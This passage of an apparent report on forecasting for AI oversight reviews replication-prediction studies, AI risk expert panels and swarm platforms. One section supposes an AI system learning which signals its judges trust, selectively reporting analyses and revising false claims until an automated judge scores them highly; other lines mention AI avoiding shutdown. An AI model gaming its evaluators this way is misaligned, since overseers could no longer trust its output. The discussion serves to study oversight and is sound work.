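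If the methods disagreed on a quarter of all claims, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points would require nearly 800 replications, and the whole programme completed 164. At least in this sample, the choice of formula mattered more than the choice of mechanism. repliCATS got 22 claims right with its worst formula and 29 with its best.

There is better evidence that people can do the task at all. The New York Times (2026) reported that SCORE's experts were right about three-quarters of the time on a larger set of 132 replications, but it didn't give separate figures for the two teams. *Predicting replicability* (2021), which pooled four earlier studies, found that markets were right on 73% of 103 findings.

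The discussion groups had done much better in a 2019 trial run. Five groups assessed 25 claims, and their combined forecasts reached 84% accuracy and an AUC of 0.94. Fraser and colleagues warned at the time that most of the papers and participants were from psychology, and that some participants may have already known the results. The lower figures on new papers suggest that this caution was justified.

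Even a perfect judge would not score 100%, because some true findings will have failed to replicate by chance. SCORE's replications were generally designed to have a 90% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size.

### A simple rule on COVID-19 preprints

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), a smaller SCORE study, compared the two mechanisms with a much cheaper alternative. It covered 100 claims from papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, and 29 of the claims had replications large enough to use.

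The study's discussion groups had four to six members each and were made up of either experienced participants or beginners. The 98 experienced participants, mostly graduate students and researchers, received $200 for assessing ten claims. The 88 beginners were undergraduates who received extra course credit. Separately, Replication Markets averaged 37 survey respondents and 16 traders per claim.

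Of the 29 findings, 19 replicated, so somebody who always predicted success would have been right 66% of the time:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always predicting success | 66% |
| Beginner groups, before discussion | 59% |
| Beginner groups, after discussion | 66% |
| Experienced groups, before discussion | 69% |
| Experienced groups, after discussion | 64% |
| Average survey answer | 72% |
| Average of the five top-ranked survey forecasters | 76% |
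| Market starting prices (from p-values alone) | 76% |
| Final market prices | 69% |

After discussion, neither kind of group beat the constant guess. The starting prices amounted to predicting success whenever the p-value was 0.001 or less, and two weeks of trading made them slightly less accurate. The difference was only two claims, so it doesn't show that trading reduced accuracy, but there is no sign that it helped. Replication Markets used the same starting prices for the 3,000 published papers, so part of its accuracy there may also have come from the p-values.

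Discussion affected the beginners more than the experienced participants. The beginners moved their estimates about five points further and narrowed their ranges, while the experienced participants' ranges stayed about the same. On the claims with known results, the beginners tended to move in the right direction. But as in the Zurich experiment, greater confidence was a poor sign of accuracy, because by most measures the beginners ended up no more accurate than the experienced groups.

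Some of the experienced groups' errors may reflect a mismatch between the question they answered and the one the researchers scored. Participants had to predict what would happen if researchers collected new data, but 13 of the 29 replications used existing datasets. After discussion, the experienced groups were right about 72% of the replications with newly collected data and 54% of the others.

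### Machines and mixed markets

DARPA originally wanted software to do this work, with the human forecasts as a benchmark. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* reports on three systems designed to predict the experts' assessments, including a market in which all the traders were programs. The systems produced scores with roughly the same distribution as the humans' scores, but couldn't separate findings that replicated from findings that failed to replicate.

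Later systems did better. In 2025 the Center for Open Science launched the Predicting Replicability Challenge, a public competition in which teams trained systems on past replications and then scored new claims. Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, which served as the baseline. The last column below shows how much more often the fifth of claims with the highest scores replicated than the fifth with the lowest:

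| Round | Teams | Claims | Teams that beat the baseline | Gap between top and bottom fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | 4 points |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 32 points |

The median AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the top models in round 2 did about as well as or better than earlier efforts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison. At least for the best systems, these results supersede the view in The New York Times' April report that AI could not make reliable predictions.

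The third round used studies of health behaviour instead of SCORE's papers. The systems still ranked claims fairly well, but they were overconfident about the ones they rated highest. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams had learned to expect the replication rates of the first two rounds (52% and 55%), while only 46% of the new findings replicated. It also cautions that 41 claims are too few for strong conclusions. An AI scorer calibrated on last year's claims could go wrong in the same way.

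Combining people with machines has not yet helped much. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) reports on markets from April 2023 in which researchers traded alongside programs trained on 402 earlier replications. The markets covered 30 claims, five from each of six fields. The 97 human participants each received $40 for an event and $25 to invest in each of its five markets, and kept their final balance from one market chosen at random.

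Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the mixed markets consistently matched or beat the alternatives, but their results are less favourable. The mixed markets were right on 16 of the 30 claims. Markets with only programs were right on 17, but they predicted success every time, with prices between 61% and 76%. A partly AI-assisted review on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, makes this point and adds that five claims per field are too few to rank the methods.

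The average gap between the price and the result was 0.45 for mixed markets and 0.47 for programs alone, and forecasting 50% on everything would have given 0.50. In the three fields that also had human-only markets, people did about as well without the programs as with them. The trading programs were simple and used 41 features of each paper, so these findings are weak evidence about what current language models could add.

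### From published papers to AI output

Forecasts of this quality are good enough for deciding what to check first. In round 2 of the challenge, about 67% of the claims in the lowest-scored fifth failed to replicate, compared with 45% of all claims. An overseer with time for 20 checks would find about 13 claims that fail to replicate by starting with the lowest scores, and nine by choosing at random. But 22% of the highest-scored fifth also failed, so claims with high scores still need checking.

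*Decision markets predict replicability of online experiments*, a Center for Open Science study that used a market to choose what to replicate, found a similar pattern. Of the 12 studies with the highest prices, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of those with the lowest.

The benefit shrinks when false claims are rare. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, and a group judges true and false claims correctly 70% of the time. The group will flag 35 of the false claims and miss 15, and it will also flag 285 true ones. Only 11% of the flagged claims are false, which is about double the original 5%, but the overseer still has 320 claims to check.

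Accuracy may also be lower on unfamiliar material. The COVID-19 study cites a project in which experts predicted whether established theories would hold in new settings and were right in only half of 22 tests. In another, experts predicted whether five cancer experiments on mice would give significant results again. None did, and the experts were right only 30% of the time.

The biggest difference is that nobody wrote SCORE's papers to deceive its judges. Some authors may have exaggerated, but they were writing for journals years before the programme began, and a small p-value was still a useful sign of a sound result. An AI system that gains from approval could learn which signs its judges trust and produce them, for example by running many analyses and reporting only the one with the smallest p-value. Automated judges might be especially vulnerable, because a system with access to one could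 revise a false claim until the judge scored it highly. SCORE's accuracy figures therefore probably overstate how accurately such judges would assess AI output meant to mislead.

Fraser and colleagues point out that a badly designed study may replicate every time without testing the idea it was meant to test. Likewise, a developer's safety test may give the same reassuring score on every run because it never measures the dangerous behaviour. An overseer should ask separately whether the result would recur and whether it supports the conclusion. Discussion groups have an advantage over markets on the second question because they give written reasons, which a checker can use to decide where to look. AUC doesn't capture this advantage.

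An organiser could measure how well either mechanism copes with deception by having one team, with AI help, write false claims designed to pass as true and mix them with ordinary ones. The judges would know that some claims were planted but not which. Since the organiser would already know that the planted claims were false, the test could include hundreds of them, far more than the 37 replications SCORE had to rely on.

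## Expert panels forecasting AI progress and AI risk

Since 2022 several organisations have asked panels of experts questions such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, mostly alongside near-term questions about AI progress. SCORE could settle its questions within a few years by paying for replications, but there is no such test for the catastrophe questions. Many of the near-term questions have now resolved, and most of the panels had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

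### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs ForecastBench, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on one or more of the threats. A post that Hadshar wrote with the institute counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while a separate post by the institute counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The second count must be right, because Hadshar's table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

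The procedure resembled the IDEA protocol but lasted four months. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone and then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and after more debate everyone forecast individually again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this. They could win money for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

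These were the median forecasts for AI:

| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions. The two groups also disagreed about other threats, but they were furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI.

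Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's forecasts by arguing. In Becker and colleagues' network experiments, people estimating calories typically gave their neighbours' answers a weight of 37%. A superforecaster who gave the experts that much weight would have raised their forecast from 0.38% to about 1.3%.

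Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when their forecasts won't be scored soon enough to embarrass them. In support of this, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. But people who sincerely think the danger will come later would also be expected to forecast this way, so the finding can't show which explanation is right.

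Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details of the question by the time it came. His team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters partly reflects who signed up and who stayed. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement treat AI risk as a priority. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

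The answer format can also greatly change people's estimates of small probabilities. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds ("1 in X") gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect superforecasters and experts less. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the eightfold gap between those two groups' estimates.

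Despite the disagreement shown in the table, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the threats. Superforecasters who thought AI was unlikely to cause extinction could still think too little money was going into preventing it.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

The organisers used reciprocal scoring for all forecasts beyond 2030 because they couldn't wait until 2100 to pay participants. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They earned more when those predictions were more accurate.

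The method is meant to give forecasters a reason to research the question properly. If you have to predict the answer of a capable group that is trying hard to be right, and you know nothing about the group's particular opinions, your best guess at its answer is your best guess at the truth. This argument fails once you know what the group thinks. Someone who believes the risk is 10%, but knows that superforecasters usually say less than 1%, earns more by predicting the lower number.

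The tournament let such a person report 10% as their own forecast and still predict 0.4% for the group. This protects honest dissent only if organisers don't later use the scores to decide whom to trust. People often assume that others think as they do, so someone's prediction of the group is likely to lean towards their own view:

$$g = wb + (1-w)M \quad\Rightarrow\quad g - M = w(b - M)$$

Here $b$ is the person's own estimate, $M$ is the group's median, $g$ is the person's prediction of that median, and $w$ is how far they assume that others agree with them. The error depends on the distance between $b$ and $M$, and the true risk doesn't appear in it.

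If the median is 0.38% and $w$ is 0.3, someone who puts the risk at 10% will miss the median by 2.9 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 0.01% will miss by 0.11. If the organiser measures errors in percentage points, people with high estimates will almost always score worst, even if the true risk is 10%, because nobody can be more than 0.38 points below the median.

The tournament's results look like this:

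| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people by 2100 | Everyone in the group | Top fifth by reciprocal score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% (88 people) | 0.088% (16 people) |
| AI experts | 3% (29 people) | 0.24% (5 people) |

Reciprocal scores are weak grounds for preferring the lower estimates. Hadshar reads them more favourably, as a sign of general accuracy that gives the lower forecasts more weight, and there is some evidence that the scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions. But Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. The two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, as the formula implies.

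Surrogate scoring has a related weakness, in that it can reward forecasters for conforming. An overseer could reduce this incentive by having them predict the judgments of a group that will know more than they do, such as a panel that will later read a developer's confidential test results. Forecasters would then have to consider what the results will show as well as what the panellists already believe.

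### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
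| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. If we count them as one event and use the averages, the ratio is about 2.5 to 1. The truth is probably closer to the lower figure, because the same general improvement in language models produced all four results.

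Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. They had expected faster change in both fields. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Over all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

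Both groups comfortably beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. It may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

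The institute had hoped to use near-term accuracy to judge whom to believe about the long run, but it found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. The test could easily have missed a modest link. In the intelligence tournament, ordinary forecasters' rankings in one season had a correlation of only 0.38 with their rankings in the next, so even a full season's score is a noisy measure of skill. With that much noise, a true correlation of 0.25 would show up as about 0.15, roughly the smallest that can be distinguished from zero with 169 participants.

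More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Sceptical and concerned forecasters

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller and more intensive format called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its summary of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls between 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, referred by people in effective altruism and by staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours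 on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their forecasts did so because of news during the project rather than anything they learned from the sceptics. They credited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

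Combining the estimates of two such groups into one number would be nearly meaningless. The average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 1.7%. The median depends on how many people from each group take part. If every sceptic's estimate is below every concerned participant's, the median is the highest sceptical estimate when sceptics outnumber concerned participants by one, and the lowest concerned estimate when they are outnumbered by one. An overseer would learn more from both figures and the reasons behind them.

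Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so unfamiliarity with those arguments didn't explain the gap. Unfamiliarity may explain more of the disagreement among AI experts in general. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding shutdown.

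The groups also agreed about much of the future. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. The sceptics' estimate for a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. They differed mainly about speed, with the median concerned participant expecting AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the median sceptic by 2450.

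This disagreement reflected different starting assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that killing everyone would remain difficult even for very capable AI. They also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after a more intelligent species arrived. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analysed arguments about AI on a popular podcast, likewise found that the two sides differed mostly over causes and predictions, and less over morals. If so, evidence could in principle settle these disputes.

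The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

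There is a mathematical reason why cruxes close so little of the gap. If a person gives the event a probability $c$, and would put the risk at $P_1$ if it happens and $P_0$ if it doesn't, their present estimate should be

$$P = cP_1 + (1-c)P_0$$

Suppose the concerned person and the sceptic both think there is a 40% chance that evaluators will find the dangerous capability. She would put the risk at 30% if they find it and 15% if they don't, so her present estimate is 21%. He would put it at 3% or 0.5%, so his is 1.5%. The gap between them is now 19.5 points. It will widen to 27 if evaluators find the capability and narrow to 14.5 if they don't, so the expected gap is still 19.5. Resolving a crux can be expected to narrow the gap only if people disagree about how it will turn out. But the 2022 tournament found surprisingly high agreement on 45 near-term indicators between the people most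 and least worried about AI.

The work on cruxes is still useful to overseers. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views, which gives evaluators a reason to look for such demonstrations and lets a regulator agree in advance on what would count as a warning. Some sceptics also regarded a 1% risk as high, and one saw no reason for policy to treat 1% and 25% differently. A regulator whose limit is 0.01% would make the same decision on either group's estimates.

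### A monthly panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in the summer of 2025 and is due to run for three years. Every month it surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Panellists give probabilities and written reasons but don't have to debate each other. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the aim is to map the range of opinion and find out why people hold their views.

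Repeating a question to the same people shows whether they change their minds. In 2025 and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the average answers of people who took part both times:

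| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between superforecasters and experts roughly halved in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. This suggests that AI's actual progress did more to bring the two groups together than months of organised argument, though the comparison with the persuasion tournament is loose because this question was milder than whether AI will kill everyone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey from May and June 2026, both groups thought that AI was more likely than not to cause a major harm by 2050.

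LEAP's near-term forecasts of what AI systems can do have mostly been too low. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI completes 80% of the time. When the spring survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public, implying that experts expected the horizon to double in about seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

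Experts also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, years earlier than expected. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems at the time, so 33% meant five correct answers. That is only about three more than the 14% forecast for 2026 implied.

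LEAP also shows how hard it is to write a question about AGI that someone can rule on. The organisers ask whether most LEAP panellists will one day agree that AGI exists, under a strict definition. The median expert gives an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does, expects it in 2050. Superforecasters expect it in 2047. Asking about other people's judgments settles who decides, but can cause confusion. The institute corrected its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after a reader objected to how it described the answers to another question of this kind. On such a question, a panellist who is sure that a fifth of the panel will call progress "rapid" should answer 20%, even if they think there is no chance that progress will be rapid.

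### Forecasters who expected fast progress

People who already expected rapid progress have done better on benchmarks. For a 2025 survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of that year. Most had come through the site's newsletter and social media posts. Half expected machines that beat humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the results:

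| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

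The forecasts for mathematics and software look slightly better than they were, because OpenAI's o3 model raised those two scores to 24% and 71.7% while the survey was still open. As in the persuasion tournament, long-run views didn't predict accuracy. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later.

Survey respondents also forecast questions close to those an overseer would ask, including whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and all three levels rose. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters, but the largest error was on weapons, the most dangerous subject.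 A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI removed the category. When the developer being assessed also defines the risk levels, it can unintentionally make a forecasting question impossible to resolve.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares many forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Todd, a LEAP panellist who had expected faster progress than most, still forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, some of the most famous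 in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. However, most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

Todd attributes some of his errors to how he extrapolated trends. If a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives 10% after three more years, while doubling every year gives 32%. Scores often grow exponentially at first and then level off near the top. Trend extrapolation did as well as the tournament's best combined forecast, but an organiser who uses it still has to judge which trend to continue.

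The AI Futures Project has expected faster progress than any of these panels. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July. Revenue, however, grew faster than the scenario had predicted.

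The AI Futures Project has updated its forecasts several times in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a leading company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, barring a deliberate slowdown, they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather keep it than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. LEAP's experts had forecast AGI, defined in roughly the same way, more than 20 years later.

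The main reason for the change was METR's October report that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4% even under their most aggressive model.

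A forecaster who is that surprised should change their mind, but the size of the change depends heavily on one uncertain number. Applying the 80% on a logarithmic scale reproduces the AI Futures Project's figure, since $2^{0.8}$ is about 1.7. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which included other laboratories' models, would give only 1.3. The AI Futures Project supported its new forecast with several methods, whose central dates ran from February 2027 to mid-2028. But most of these methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is little evidence that those inputs are right. An overseer who has already read METR's report should not count the AI Futures Project's forecast as an independent warning.

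## Real-time swarm platforms

A real-time swarm usually answers a question in less than a minute, compared with weeks or months for an expert panel on AI. Swarms are faster because their members don't write out reasons or wait for a second round.

Most of the evidence on swarms comes from Unanimous AI, the American company behind the best-known platform. In its older design, members pull a marker across a screen. In its newer one, they talk in small chat rooms, and AI agents relay points from room to room.

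### Pulling a marker

The older design imitates honeybees, whose scouts compete for support for different nest sites until one site has enough. Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, used it to have radiologists judge how likely patients were to have pneumonia. It works like this:

1. The possible answers appear around the edge of the screen, with a round marker called a puck in the middle. The radiologists had five answers, from "0–5%" to "85–100%".
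2. Each member uses a mouse to place a small magnet next to the puck, which pulls the puck in that direction. The closer the magnet is to the puck's edge, the harder it pulls.
3. The puck moves with the combined pull. Members have to keep following it with their magnets or their pull fades. They can hold their course, ease off or switch to another answer.
4. The software compares the members' behaviour throughout and adjusts how much each pull counts. It tries to infer conviction from whether a person holds firm, compromises or keeps changing.
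5. The group has decided when the puck reaches an answer. If that doesn't happen within about a minute, the platform records that there was no consensus.

The algorithm is proprietary, so an outside overseer can't check whose pull counted most.

The radiologists were anonymous to one another and could not speak. Once they had settled on an answer, the software turned their pulls into a more exact probability. If $F_i$ is the total pull towards range $i$ and $v_i$ is the midpoint of that range, the result is

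$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_i F_i^2\, v_i}{\sum_i F_i^2}$$

Squaring gives the most popular range extra weight. Suppose 60% of the pull goes to the range from 5 to 25% (midpoint 15%) and 40% to the range from 0 to 5% (midpoint 2.5%). An ordinary weighted average would be 10%, but the formula gives 11.2%. It also can't return anything below 2.5%, the lowest midpoint, so a group judging a one-in-a-thousand risk would need different ranges.

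### Accuracy against simple votes

Five studies compared marker or slider swarms with something simpler:

| Task | Members | Swarm | Comparison | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, correct diagnoses | 13 radiologists in two groups | 84% | 80% (average of private probabilities) | Developer, Stanford and Duke |
| Market prices, correct direction | 7 to 36 traders a week | 77.0% | 66.2% (most popular private answer) | Developer, with an MIT co-author |
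| Hockey games, correct winner | 25 to 36 fans a week | 61% | 55% (expected from betting odds) | Developer |
| Knee scans, correct on whether there was damage | 3 specialists | 75% | 64% (majority vote) | University of California, San Francisco |
| General knowledge, average error of the group | 48 volunteers | 9.0 points | 9.9 points (average private answer) | Master's student in Rotterdam |

The swarm did better every time, but often by a small margin. In the X-ray study, two groups of radiologists diagnosed the same 50 patients, first privately and then as a swarm. The average radiologist got 38 right. Diagnosing pneumonia whenever the average of a group's private probabilities was above 50% got 40 right for both groups, and each swarm got 42 right.

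Even those two extra patients may be partly due to the 50% cut-off. The averaged probabilities caught 62.5% of the pneumonia cases and the swarms caught 70%, so a lower cut-off might have helped the averages. On AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, the swarms scored 0.868 and the averages 0.853. The Brier scores were also close, at 0.134 for the swarms and 0.140 for the averages. Patel and colleagues report that the difference in correct diagnoses was statistically significant, but the differences in AUC and Brier score were not.

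*“Human Swarming” Amplifies Accuracy and ROI when Forecasting Financial Markets* (Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2019) reported the largest gain over a vote among the company's own marker studies. Every week for 19 weeks, traders forecast whether American shares, gold, gold-mining shares and oil would rise or fall over the next three days. Out of roughly 75 forecasts, the swarms got about eight more right than the vote did. Gold and gold-mining shares tend to move together, so there were fewer independent tests than forecasts. The vote was also a weak comparison. The traders had said whether they expected each price to move "by a little" or "by a lot", partly to show how confident they were, and a better poll could have weighted their votes by those answers.

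*Artificial Swarm Intelligence vs Vegas Betting Markets* (Rosenberg and Willcox, 2018) is much less impressive than its abstract makes it sound. The swarm's reported 85% win rate, against an expected 62%, comes from 20 hockey "picks of the week", of which the swarm got 17 right, although the abstract's wording suggests that it covers all 200 games. If each pick had a 62% chance, 17 or more wins would happen by luck about 2.4% of the time, not the 0.6% that the paper gives. Over all 200 games, the swarm's lead over the odds was not quite significant (p = 0.0665). The fans in the swarm also filled in a survey before each session, but the paper compares the swarm only with the betting market, so it doesn't show whether a plain vote among the same fans would have done as well.

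None of these studies compared swarms with a well-weighted poll like the one in the intelligence tournament. That would be the fair comparison, because the swarm software also weights its members.

### Tests outside the company

Two studies by outside researchers come closest to independent replications, although both used the company's platform. In *Utilizing a Digital Swarm Intelligence Platform to Improve Consensus Among Radiologists*, Shah, Nunes and colleagues (2022) asked three specialists to look for damaged cartilage in 36 knee scans. The specialists read the scans alone and then, at least 15 days later, as a swarm. Surgeons had looked inside the same knees, and their findings served as the correct answers.

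| Method | Damaged knees found (of 21) | Healthy knees cleared (of 15) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| Most confident specialist | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Swarm | 19 | 8 | 27 |

The specialists' vote found damage in almost every knee. Their swarm corrected much of that bias but missed two injuries. An organiser could have got half the improvement by asking the specialists how confident they were and following the most confident one. Five trainees showed a similar pattern. By majority vote they judged every knee damaged, but as a swarm they cleared five of the healthy ones and failed to agree on one scan. Shah and colleagues say the study was too small to show a statistically significant difference.

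Magoulas (2023), in *The wisdom of the crowd versus the power of the swarm*, tested a newer version in which each member moves a slider and sees everyone else's answers change live. He asked 48 friends, relatives and acquaintances to estimate ten percentages, such as the share of people who are left-handed. The group average improved on five questions, got worse on four and stayed the same on one. Individuals' average error fell from 15.7 points to 12.7, while the error of the group average fell only from 9.9 to 9.0. The network experiments with calories and crowds had also found that individuals improved more than the group.

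One platform rule may have made the group somewhat less accurate. Participants had to move their sliders by at least two points or their answers would not count. Their private answers about the share of the planet covered by water averaged 71.0%, almost exactly right, but the swarm then moved to 73.3%. Magoulas suspects that the rule forced people away from an answer they already knew.

### Linked conversations

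People can't make arguments by moving a puck, so the company's newer design lets them talk. A chat with dozens of people turns into a series of monologues. *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) describes software that avoids this by splitting the group into rooms of about five people, all discussing the same question. An AI agent in each room follows the conversation, picks out the main claims and the arguments for and against them, and repeats them in a neighbouring room as if it were a participant there. This way, a good point can spread through the whole group.

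The software estimates from the chat how strongly members support each answer and calculates a weighted average, so members don't have to vote at the end. The group's answer is therefore partly a language model's interpretation of what people wrote.

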